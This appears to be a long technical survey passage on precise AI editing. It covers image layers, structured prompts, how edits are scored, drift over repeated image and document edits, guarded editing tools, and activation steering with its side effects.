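*Qwen-Image-Layered* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that image editors struggle with consistency because an ordinary picture fuses all its content into one canvas. In a layered image, a layer hides the background at opacity α = 1 and is invisible at α = 0.

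Suppose the organiser's poster has four layers: the evening sky, the town hall, the lanterns and the date. She deletes the date layer and types "Friday 12 June" in a new layer in the same place. No model has to run. The sky behind the old letters is already there, and every pixel outside the old and new letters stays identical. She can also enlarge the date or move it to the top, which would be awkward with inpainting because the model would have to fill the gap and match the lettering in a new place.

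Usually, though, she has only the flat poster that the model gave her, so software must recover the layers from it. This is difficult because, for each pixel, the picture gives only the three numbers in C (red, green and blue), and the software must work out seven others, the three in F, the three in B and the value of α. For example, a light grey pixel with a brightness of 0.6 at the edge of a letter could be solid grey, or it could be white with α = 0.5 over a dark sky with a brightness of 0.2, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both fit the picture, so a model has to choose between them using what it has learned about lettering and skies.

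Qwen-Image-Layered was built for this kind of editing and generates a set of transparent layers from a flat picture. Users can then resize, move or recolour each layer without affecting the others, according to Qwen's page for the model. Because the layers contain only pixels, text such as a date becomes a picture of letters that users can't retype. To change it, they would have to delete the layer and find a matching typeface. *Decomposition of Graphic Design with Unified Multimodal Model* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attempts the larger task of recovering each layer's attributes as well as its pixels.

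They also name recovering hidden areas as a main difficulty. Where the letters cover plain sky, a model can fill in more sky and nobody will notice. But if the letters cover a musician's face, the real face is not in the file, and the model can only generate a likely one.

Posters are still easier to split into layers than photographs. *LiWi* (2026), a paper on splitting photographs, explains that methods for graphic design rely on clean edges and well-organised layers, while photographs contain shadows, reflections, translucent things and soft transitions that belong to several objects at once. For example, if a lantern's glow on a wall ends up in the wall's layer, it will stay behind when someone moves the lantern. *RevealLayer* (2026) describes a system that separates objects after a user draws boxes around them. It lists heavy overlap, transparent areas and dense repeating textures as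 cases with no single right answer.

### Structured descriptions

A user can also edit a picture by changing a written description of it. FIBO-Edit, an open-weight editor with 8 billion parameters, takes the original picture and a description in JSON, a format that stores information in named fields. The fields cover properties such as lighting, composition, style and camera settings. Another model writes the description from the picture and the user's request. The user can then change one field, keep the others word for word, and add a mask to limit the change to one area.

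Bria AI (2026), the company behind FIBO-Edit, advertises edits with "no ambiguity, no surprises". The claim holds for the description. Rewording one sentence of an ordinary prompt may change the meaning of the rest, whereas here the organiser can check that only the lighting field has changed and reuse the same setting on ten posters. But the model still generates a new picture, and a change of lighting affects how every surface looks. In July 2026, Bria AI released new weights that keep a person's identity more consistent, so the fields had evidently not been enough to keep a face the same. The fields also don't control details that their author left out. For example, "a crowd with lanterns" doesn't determine who stands where.

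What a user can alter exactly thus depends on what the method stores separately. The table compares the main options.

| Method | What stays exact | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting in latent space | Nothing exactly, though the area outside the mask stays very close | Reflections and shadows outside the mask |
| Pasting original pixels back | Every pixel outside the mask | Seams, poorly placed masks |
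| Inversion | Nothing exactly | Errors in retracing the noise |
| Instruction-trained editor | Nothing exactly | Faint changes almost everywhere |
| Edge, depth or pose map | The map, which the picture follows approximately | Colours, textures and faces |
| Layers from the original design file | All other layers | Shadows and glow stored in the wrong layer |
| Layers recovered from a flat picture | The other recovered layers | Hidden areas, overlaps, transparency |
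| Structured description | All other fields of the description | Details that no field records |

### How to score an edit

A local edit can fail because the date is still wrong or because the town hall has changed. Researchers score these failures separately because a single score can conceal one of them. Suppose a program scores each poster on how well the date was corrected, then subtracts a penalty for damage elsewhere. A poster with a perfect date and a garbled sponsor's logo gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. One with a slightly uneven date and an intact logo gets 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, so the poster with the garbled logo scores higher. A heavier penalty would reverse this ranking, but Jiang and colleagues proved that no fixed penalty matches the results of two separate pass marks in every case, so the program will either accept some edits with too much damage or reject some good ones.

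Preservation scores also have a weakness, since an editor can get a perfect score by returning the original image. Jiang and colleagues' results show how large the effect is. They measured similarity to the target picture with DINOv2, a neural network that compares the content of images. They used CLIP, a network that links images to text, to test whether the picture had changed in the direction the instruction describes.

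| Picture returned | Match with instruction | Similarity to target | Pixels outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no edit | 0.000 | 0.868 | Identical |
| Qwen-Image-Edit's output | 0.058 | 0.666 | 12.1 decibels |
| The same output, original pixels pasted back | 0.069 | 0.853 | Identical |
| FLUX.1 Fill's output, original pixels pasted back | 0.064 | 0.870 | Identical |
| ConserveEdit's choice from several attempts | 0.081 | 0.850 | Identical |

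The unedited original was more similar to the target than almost every real edit was. A local edit leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the original and the target are already nearly the same. FLUX.1 Fill beat the original by only 0.002. In one test, Qwen-Image-Edit's output had to pass the preservation check without any pasting. All 8,424 attempts failed, so the system returned the original every time and got the high similarity score in the first row.

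ConserveEdit generates four attempts at an edit in each of up to two rounds. It uses the mask to paste each attempt into the original image, and accepts one only if it passes separate tests for progress, preservation and image quality. It accepted no attempt for 13% of the edits, often because the progress test missed a valid change. Compared with simple pasting, it improves the match with the instruction rather than preservation, which comes from the mask. The evaluation did not measure which results people preferred.

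Other studies use AI models as judges. *MTEdit* (2026) has a judge rate preservation from 0 to 10 and tells it not to reward instruction following, so an unedited picture should get a 10. Dorfman and colleagues therefore report a separate score for instruction following, to detect methods that look stable because they skip edits. *VibeEdit* (2026) uses three groups of yes-or-no questions: whether the edit succeeded, whether the rest stayed the same, and whether the edited area looks good and fits its surroundings. Its developers also use the answers as rewards in training, so an editor that does nothing loses the points for success.

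The choice of judge can affect the result. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score preservation and Gemini 3 Flash to score correctness, in separate runs. It also calculated SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures patch by patch. The paper's selective method, which departs from pure editing for part of the denoising, lowered SSIM significantly, but the drop in GPT-4.1's score was not significant. GPT-4.1 may have missed small changes, or rightly ignored changes that no viewer would care about. Its score is probably good enough for a festival poster, but SSIM matters more for a medical image or a photograph used as evidence.

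### What current editors offer

Open-weight editors now include several of these methods in one model. FLUX 3 Image Klein uses boxes to confine edits and combines up to ten reference pictures, so the organiser can supply the festival's real logo instead of describing it.

Qwen-Image-2.1, which Alibaba released in September 2026, has 7 billion weights in its image generator. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, lists its editing features from the company's model page. Users can mark a local change with a circle, a brush stroke or a separate mask. The model can also produce transparent pictures directly, edit transparent layers and cut a subject out of a photograph. The organiser could generate the date as a transparent layer and place it over her poster, so she would not have to separate the date from the poster later. A faster version, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, also edits pictures, and Qwen offers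 it under a research licence.

The closed editors from OpenAI and Ideogram offer similar controls, and both let users add a mask to a written instruction. Their quality is harder to compare with that of the open models, because the open models' developers produced the rankings.

Black Forest Labs ranks FLUX 3 Image Klein first for editing in its internal tests, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 and two closed models, Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro]. The comparison includes no editor from OpenAI or Google. The company uses Elo ratings, which turn the results of paired comparisons into points. FLUX 3 Image Klein scored 70 points higher in editing than an earlier open model, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Under the usual Elo formula, it would win about 60% of direct comparisons with that model.

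Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that Qwen's developers claim Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0. The developers again evaluated their own model on their own benchmark. Their claim also concerns image generation, and a model that generates better images may still be worse at changing one part of an existing image while keeping the rest.

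*Boogu-Image-0.1*, which describes an open model family that includes two editors, reports results "approaching leading closed-source systems" in its own evaluation on standard benchmarks. It puts the theoretical training cost of the base model at only about $400,000. It also notes that closed products such as Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2 owe their performance to a whole system rather than a single model, and that their makers disclose little about that system. Comparing downloaded weights with a closed product may therefore partly measure the software around the model, such as tools that rewrite the user's prompt.

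These rankings make it plausible that open editors are close to the closed ones, but they don't prove it, and a general ranking is weak evidence of how well an editor preserves the rest of an image. For changing the date on the organiser's poster, the method may matter more than the model. The best-ranked editor may still alter a face in the crowd if it works only from a written instruction. With a careful mask and the original pixels pasted back outside it, even a mediocre editor leaves the rest of the poster untouched.

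## Errors that build up over repeated edits

The festival organiser will probably want more than one change. After correcting the date, she asks for warmer lanterns, then a second sponsor's logo, then a smaller headline, each time giving the editing model the last picture it produced. A flaw too faint to notice in one picture becomes part of the input for the next. The unrequested change that builds up this way is called drift. It weakens user control because someone can approve every edit and still end up with a poster they would have rejected at the start.

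### How small errors compound

Dorfman and colleagues trace drift in images to a mismatch between training and use. The "before" images in an editing model's training pairs are usually clean. In a series of edits, every input after the first is the model's own output, with slightly wrong colours or smoothed textures. Because the model is trained to keep whatever the instruction doesn't mention, it tends to keep these flaws and add new ones. With each round, the input looks less like its training images.

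Errors can build up even when the instructions ask for no change. In one series of 15 instructions, ten only told FLUX.2 klein to "keep the image as is", but the picture still lost the fine texture of an animal's fur and developed a strong colour shift. Image quality held up over long series when each edit replaced the subject and the background. Dorfman and colleagues think this is because the model was generating new content instead of preserving old details.

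Losses compound over repeated edits. If each edit keeps a share q of the content, n edits keep qⁿ. If a document loses 25% of its content over 20 edits, then q = 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986, an average loss of about 1.4% per edit. A 1,000-word press release would lose about 14 words in the first edit, which a busy reader could easily miss, and 250 words after 20 edits. Halving the loss to 0.7% per edit would leave about 87% of the document intact after 20 edits.

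### Eight image edits in a row

*MTEdit* includes a test with 100 series of eight edits each. After every edit, its AI judge compares the new picture with the original, taking into account all the instructions so far, and rates preservation out of 10 (listed as consistency in the table). Two other networks rate how good the picture looks from 0 to 5, without seeing the original. The first three editors in the table are closed, and the other three have open weights.

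| Editor | Consistency after 1 edit | After 4 edits | After 8 edits | Image quality after 1 edit | After 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.79 | 9.06 | 7.51 | 4.17 | 4.05 |
| GPT Image 2 | 8.72 | 7.82 | 5.81 | 4.22 | 4.17 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.60 | 7.69 | 4.52 | 4.27 | 3.75 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 9.19 | 7.53 | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 9.43 | 7.51 | 5.56 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
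| Qwen-Image-MTEdit | 9.54 | 8.82 | 6.42 | 4.23 | 4.33 |

A scoring rule makes the decline in consistency look steeper than it would to someone viewing the pictures. If a picture scores below 6 for consistency or following the instruction, the series counts as failed and gets zeros for all later edits. If 25 of 100 series have failed and the other 75 average 8, the overall score is 6, although most of the pictures are still good. The rule makes sense for a user who would have to start over after a failure, but the scores do not describe a typical picture.

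Image quality barely fell for most editors. After eight edits a poster may look as polished as ever while showing a noticeably different crowd.

An editor can also learn drift from its training data. Developers often create long editing series by running an existing editor repeatedly, so the later pictures in each series already contain accumulated flaws. *MTEdit* instead used a closed model to generate four successive stages at once, as the quarters of a single large picture, which software then cut apart. It tested this method by training two copies of the same Qwen editor, one on each kind of data, with 10,000 series each and identical starting pictures and instructions. After eight edits, the copy trained on jointly generated stages scored 4.44 for consistency and the other scored 3.84. Both scores are low, so cleaner data helps but does not solve the problem.

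### Drift towards a model's preferred textures

Some drift moves an image toward the textures and style that the model tends to produce. *Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening gradually in areas that nobody asked to change. Each picture in the series may look realistic, but a weathered brick wall might become a little more even in every round until it looks like the brick walls the model usually draws.

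A common way to measure preservation can miss this buildup of errors. Software compares the pictures before and after an edit, treats the pixels that changed least as background, and calculates the peak signal-to-noise ratio for those pixels only. For several editors, this ratio rose from one edit to the next, as if they were getting better at preserving the background.

For example, suppose a patch of wall has a brightness of 0.80, and each edit moves it halfway toward 0.40, the value the model tends to produce.

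| Edit | Brightness | Change in this edit | Signal-to-noise ratio for this edit | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 14 decibels | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20 decibels | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 26 decibels | 0.35 |

The score improves because there is less left to change, even as the wall drifts further from the original. Comparing the result with the first picture would reveal this drift. The method of choosing the background makes the problem worse because it excludes the pixels that changed most.

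Ye and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They tested 96 sessions of only three edits each, and they support the claim about lost faithfulness mainly with example pictures. But whatever causes the drift, a score that compares each version only with the one before it cannot measure the total change.

### Twenty edits to a text document

Drift in text is hard to measure because a requested edit may legitimately change most of a document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this problem by using reversible edits. In one task, a language model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so anything missing or wrong is an error from one of the two steps.

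Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, chains ten such round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. It covers 52 professional domains, from Python code and crystallography to recipes and music notation, with 310 sets of real documents. Separate software for each domain scores how much of the content has survived. For a recipe, it compares the ingredients, the steps and the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

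All 19 models damaged the documents, losing about half of the content on average. The three best models lost an average of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT 5.4 kept 71.5%. Python was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains.

The figure of 1.4% per edit is an average, and the losses were much less even. About 80% of the total damage came from round trips that lost at least ten percentage points at once. Within 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had at least one such failure. A user may see several flawless edits, start to trust the model, and then lose a large part of the document in a single step. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, so a document of the right length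 may still be wrong.

Longer documents lost more of their content. GPT 5.4 kept 91% of the content in 1,000-token documents but only 60% in 10,000-token documents. Removing irrelevant files from the input raised its score from 71.5% to 77.8%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60%, and it was still losing content, though more slowly.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about six percentage points on average, and GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%. A program can change one line without retyping the rest, but the models often wrote out whole files anyway. Working with tools also gave them two to five times as much text to process.

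A small version of the test with nine image models produced far worse scores. No model scored above 65% after two interactions, and the best final score was 30%. This version covered only six settings, and its image scores are not directly comparable with scores for a set of accounts.

Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, calls the benchmark a stress test that simulates work with little human checking between steps. Its tools were much simpler than those in commercial products, which can reduce the damage by verifying results. The scores also don't measure whether users got their work done. But the original paper argues that real documents are often longer and real instructions less clear, which would make the damage worse.

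The models did worse at splitting and merging whole documents than at making local changes. So the organiser can expect less damage if she asks for one new sentence in a press release, though the test doesn't show how much less.

All these models date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o kept only 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o tested. Current models probably do better, but tests of single edits suggest that models newer than those in DELEGATE-52 still tend to change too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) had models repair programs for which the smallest correct fix was known. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, solved 82% of the tasks, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. The difference shows that a capable model doesn't have to rewrite so much.

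### Going back to the original

The most direct way to stop errors from compounding is to start each edit from the original. For her fifth change, the organiser would give the editor the first poster and a list of all five requests, so the picture goes through the model once instead of five times. But the model then has to make all five changes correctly at once, and the four she has already approved may come out differently. This method is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

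That evidence comes from the training method that Dorfman and colleagues call ACEdit. They trained an editor, the student, on series of ten edits in which it always worked on its own previous output. The student therefore learned from the kind of flawed input it would meet in use. Its result after edit e is

I_e = G(I_(e−1), c_e)

where G is the student, I_(e−1) is its previous picture and c_e is the new instruction. The difficulty is telling the student what it should have produced. A single correct picture would not do, because a request for a red boat has many good results.

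Dorfman and colleagues trained the student editor using a second editor as its teacher. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it receives the clean original I₀ and all the instructions so far, c₁ to c_e, as one request. The software adds noise to the student's picture, and the teacher predicts how to get back to a clean image. A third model, which learns to imitate the student's current output, makes its own prediction from the same noisy picture. The difference between the two predictions shows how the student's pictures depart from clean edits of the original, and training adjusts the student to reduce that difference.

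They then tested the result on 252 series of ten edits to real photographs. An AI judge rated preservation and instruction following from 1 to 5.

| Version of FLUX.2 klein | Preservation after ten edits | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| ACEdit | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| Same training, but the teacher gets only the student's last picture and the latest instruction | 2.28 | 3.23 |
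| ACEdit, but the student also gets the original picture | 4.08 | 2.80 |

ACEdit preserved much more of the picture than the base model and followed instructions about as well. When the teacher worked from the student's last picture instead of the clean original, the student preserved less than the base model, probably because the teacher preserved the accumulated flaws along with the real details. Training on flawed pictures is therefore not enough unless the teacher also has the clean original.

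Giving the student the original image as well improved preservation further, but it also undid earlier edits. A stool that had turned yellow in the third edit was blue again by the sixth. An organiser who uploads her first poster as a reference alongside the current one may likewise find that the old date returns.

When ACEdit was trained on series of five edits instead of ten, preservation after ten edits reached only 3.29, so most of the gain depended on training with long series. It also keeps the base model's weaknesses. In one example, an instruction to make a hiker smile removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added.

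Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFlow*, anchor the edit during generation instead and need no training. Their software first retraces the path from the source picture to noise. On the way back, it mixes two directions at each step:

v = v_source + α(v_target − v_source)

With α = 0 the path leads back to the source picture, and with α = 1 it follows only the new prompt. Dao and colleagues report that the method also works for several edits in a row without significant drift, but their main comparisons with other methods use single edits. Like ACEdit, the method requires access to the model's weights.

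### Changing only the marked part

Pasting the old pixels back outside the mask after each edit keeps the area outside all the masks identical through any number of edits, provided that the organiser saves the poster in a lossless format. Drift can then occur only where she has asked for changes.

Automatic versions are less reliable. Dorfman and colleagues tested software that restores the old pixels wherever an edit has changed them only slightly. It raised the base model's preservation score from 3.03 to 3.32, but left pale, blocky patches on a wall because it kept fragments of earlier pictures that no longer fitted.

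The Agent Banana system cuts out the area around the object to be changed, edits only that piece at full resolution, and blends it back in. This preserved the background better in the three-edit sessions, with a structural similarity score of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for Nano Banana Pro on its own. Agent Banana was only slightly better at preserving the properties of other objects (0.871 against 0.861), and it followed instructions less well (0.849 against 0.911).

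For text, the strictest approach is to keep the model from writing the document. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested this on configuration files, which tell servers how to run a program. The model names the setting and its new value, and ordinary software replaces only the characters of the old value. If the software can't find the setting or finds several candidates, it rejects the edit.

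Davineni compared this with other methods on 83 known changes, with five runs each. The replacement software made all 415 edits correctly, as its design guarantees. When the models rewrote the whole file, the small Gemini 3.7 Flash got 2.4% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 97.6% right. If every edit independently had a 97.6% chance of success, the chance of 20 correct edits in a row would be 0.976²⁰, or about 62%. But Claude's errors were clustered in six of the 83 tasks, which it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

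Having the model write a list of changes, known as a diff or patch, also introduced errors. A common tool applied 96% of Claude's patches, but about one in seven of those produced a wrong result without warning. Nearly all the tasks came from a single file and changed a single value, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The method also can't help with a request such as "make the second paragraph friendlier", which has no single value to replace.

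Edits to prose need looser limits. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets them with a machine-readable contract for each edit to a document in LaTeX, a typesetting system for scientific papers. For a change of title, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and require the author's name and certain section labels to stay. It also records which version of the document the edit is based on. Software checks a preview of the edit against the contract, then saves either exactly that preview or nothing.

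Chen and colleagues tested three smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and planted errors, such as a deleted citation, during editing. When the models rewrote whole files, they completed 8 of 179 tasks. With patches and no contract, they completed 46 of 180, and 132 planted errors reached the saved documents. With contracts that a language model wrote from the user's instruction, they completed 161 of 180, and no planted errors reached the saved documents. The contracts covered the kinds of errors the researchers planted, so the result doesn't show that they would stop a well-placed but false sentence.

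*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that limits each edit to a bounded passage and accepts it only if the document still compiles and its numbers pass a check. The test used 24 short manuscripts and one model.

### Difference views and version history

A difference view shows what has changed between two versions, for example by marking added words in green and deleted ones in red. For text, ordinary software can produce it exactly, without relying on the model's description of its edits. It works well for catching the kind of damage that strong models did in DELEGATE-52, because a wrong amount in an otherwise intact list stands out once it is marked. It works less well after a large reorganisation, when nearly every line has moved.

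Images are harder to check because an editor may slightly alter almost every pixel. Marking every change would cover the whole poster, but if faint changes were hidden, the organiser would miss early drift. The most useful comparison is with the last version the organiser checked carefully, because each edit may look harmless on its own.

The RevGuard experiment supports automatic checks of a preview, but it did not test whether a person looking at the preview would have caught the same errors. Difference views are therefore a plausible safeguard for human users, but their value depends on whether people notice the marked changes.

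A version history keeps every earlier state so that the user can return to any of them. DELEGATE-52 gives a good reason to keep one, because if most of the damage comes from a few bad steps, going back to the version before a bad step recovers most of what was lost. If each edit instead caused a steady loss of 1.4%, going back one version would recover very little. Agent Banana includes an undo function based on such a history, but its evaluation measured the system as a whole, so the benefit of undoing edits has not been measured.

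Keeping versions doesn't stop a bad edit from entering the document. Chen and colleagues also tested Git, the standard version-control software for programmers, which can combine two people's changes to the same starting version. In 180 trials it merged the changes without a conflict 176 times, but 123 planted errors got through because Git had no information about which changes the instruction permitted. The earlier versions were still available, but someone had to notice an error before they could undo it, just as the organiser has to spot what went wrong before she can restore the right poster from her folder.

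## Steering a model through its internal signals

The festival organiser can undo a bad edit once she notices it, but she would rather get the right output in the first place. Prompts often fail to produce it. Activation steering instead uses software to change the numbers that the network computes while it is producing an output. The weights don't change, so the model behaves normally again as soon as the software stops.

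### Finding and adding a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which are the same in every run.

Many behaviours seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. To find the direction for formality, software runs the model on formal and informal examples, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts:

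v = (average with the behaviour) − (average without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. The examples need to match closely in everything but formality, because if the formal ones are also longer, v will partly represent length.

To steer the model, the software adds this direction to the activations at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the software scales v to length 1 and adds it at every token of the prompt and the answer.

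Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with the values (3, 4), and formality had the direction (1, 0). Steering toward formality with a strength of 1 gives (4, 4). If reading difficulty has the direction (0.6, 0.8), this also raises it from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. This side effect occurs because the two directions are not at right angles. Chang and colleagues saw formality and reading difficulty change together when they steered with prompts, too.

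In this example, steering along (0.8, −0.6) would change the activations to (3.8, 3.4), which raises formality by 0.8 and leaves difficulty at 5.0. This works less reliably in real models, because the later layers transform whatever the software adds. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work on personality traits in which the directions still interfered with each other after they were made perpendicular.

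### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Subtracting averages requires new examples for every behaviour, whereas a sparse autoencoder provides many directions at once. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and try to name each one by looking at the texts where it is active. To steer with a feature, software sets it to a chosen level while the model runs.

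In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct medical errors. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, which recognised 65 of the 144 that described a hazard. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features and found 3,695 linked to hazards. Setting the top 20 to the levels typical of recognised hazards corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Doubling the levels gave the same result.

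The autoencoder may be part of the problem. It learned from only about 63,000 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and used 1,455 features for a typical token, far more than a few. But the model did contain the information needed for the right answer. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a simple classifier that read the activations ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

Steering with the average difference between recognised and missed hazards worked better, but only at high strength. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 misses and made four correct answers wrong. At a strength of 1, it corrected five misses and made five correct answers wrong, while a random direction corrected seven misses. So adjusting a signal may be a poor way to change the output, even when software can read that signal reliably.

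### How steering compares with prompting

The largest comparison so far is SteerScope, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. Most of the methods work on activations, but some use prompting or further training. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated questions, and most were tested on 500 concepts.

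SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, on a scale from 0 to 2, and eleven measure side effects, such as changes in fluency, relevance to the question, mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The remaining three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The table shows some results for the smaller model on 50 concepts, with each activation method at the strength that gave the best overall score.

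| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (imitates a prompt inside the model) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS (direction learned from preferred answers) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Any activation method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects on average. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the eleven side-effect metrics by an average of 12% of their range.

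An average like this depends on how much each metric counts, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. With weightings concentrated on just a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore have good reason to prefer activation steering.

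The prompts in this test were also better than most people would write. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote them for each concept. The task itself almost guarantees some loss of relevance, such as when an answer about tax returns has to mention sailing. Making an already suitable text slightly more formal might do less damage. Both tested models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

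### What adjustable strength still offers

The organiser can prompt for "slightly" or "much" more formality, but models often change the text too much or too little. With activation steering, she could instead set the strength α to 0.4, look at the result and try 0.6. Yang and colleagues tested 14 strengths for most activation methods and found that the effect and the side effects generally grew together. A user can therefore choose how severe a side effect to accept for a stronger effect, and can reach stronger effects than the prompt achieved.

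Weak steering sometimes improved a quality it wasn't meant to change. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that they came from overlap between behaviours rather than from the disturbance itself.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, argue that activation steering can work as well as prompting if it imitates it. They treat a prompt as a kind of activation steering the model performs on itself. To measure a prompt's effect, they run the same answer through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtract one set of activations from the other. With a prompt that made a small Llama model flatter the user, the activations changed a lot at some tokens and barely at all at others, whereas the standard steering method applies the same strength at every token.

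Their replacement adjusts the push for each token:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

If w · h + b is 1.5 for one token and −0.4 for the next, the software steers the first at 1.5 times the set strength and does not steer the second. Training uses examples in which the prompt worked, and adjusts v, w and b until the activations resemble those the prompt produced. A-PSR, the version in the SteerScope table, does this at every layer.

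AxBench, an earlier benchmark, combines concept, relevance and fluency in one score from 0 to 2. On this benchmark, A-PSR scored 0.871 with the smaller Gemma 2 and 1.120 with the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Plain differences of averages scored 0.178 and 0.322, and autoencoder features scored 0.151 and 0.191. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared answers of equal coherence, A-PSR also beat prompting at giving three models traits such as flattery.

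A-PSR did less well with formatting instructions. Its best version followed more of them than prompting on only one of four models. On the larger Gemma 2, it followed 72%, compared with 86% for prompting. Some instructions, such as "include two sections", contain a number that a single direction can't express.

SteerScope, which came out five months later, confirms that A-PSR beats prompting on the AxBench score, but this advantage disappears when side effects, including those on mathematics and bias, count too. Heyman and Vandeputte's own breakdown had already shown a noticeable loss of relevance on the smaller model. Imitating prompting clearly improves on older steering methods, but it hasn't yet solved the problem of side effects.

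Combining steering with prompting may be the most useful option. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a single-layer version of their method to a prompt, the four models followed 83% to 93% of the formatting instructions, compared with 62% to 86% with the prompt alone. The answers' coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

### Forecasting side effects

Someone steering a model would like to know the side effects in advance. Ong and colleagues first measured how common they are. They listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusing harmful requests, and looked for directions that reliably changed them in three open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They found such directions for 47 or 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. They then steered each of these behaviours at five strengths, generating about 128,000 answers per model, and had another model rate every answer from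 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs were coupled: steering one behaviour measurably changed the other. A typical coupling moved the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of usable strengths, while random directions moved it by about 0.007. Much of this came from a single pattern in which behaviours such as taking initiative and explaining in depth tended to rise together while conciseness fell, or the reverse.

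The couplings in the real models were often asymmetric, unlike the example with two activations, where steering either formality or difficulty by 1 raises the other by 0.6. Among pairs with measurable effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, making Gemma-3-4B more thorough also made it disclose more uncertainty, but making it disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough.

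This undermines a common safety check, which compares the two directions and assumes that similar ones have similar effects. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict when two directions affect each other in opposite ways. The best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in the couplings.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered answers, about 1,300 to 2,000 per model. From these, software learns how activations at the steered layer relate to those a few layers later, and which direction there best indicates each behaviour. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

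(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction, W describes how it changes on the way through the layers, and rⱼ is the direction that indicates behaviour j. Suppose the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.4, −0.5). Reading difficulty along (0.6, 0.8) then gives 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16, so steering towards formality would make the text easier, although comparing the original directions suggested the opposite.

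For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect. The affected behaviour's usual sensitivity was a better predictor of size, but measuring it requires earlier steering experiments.

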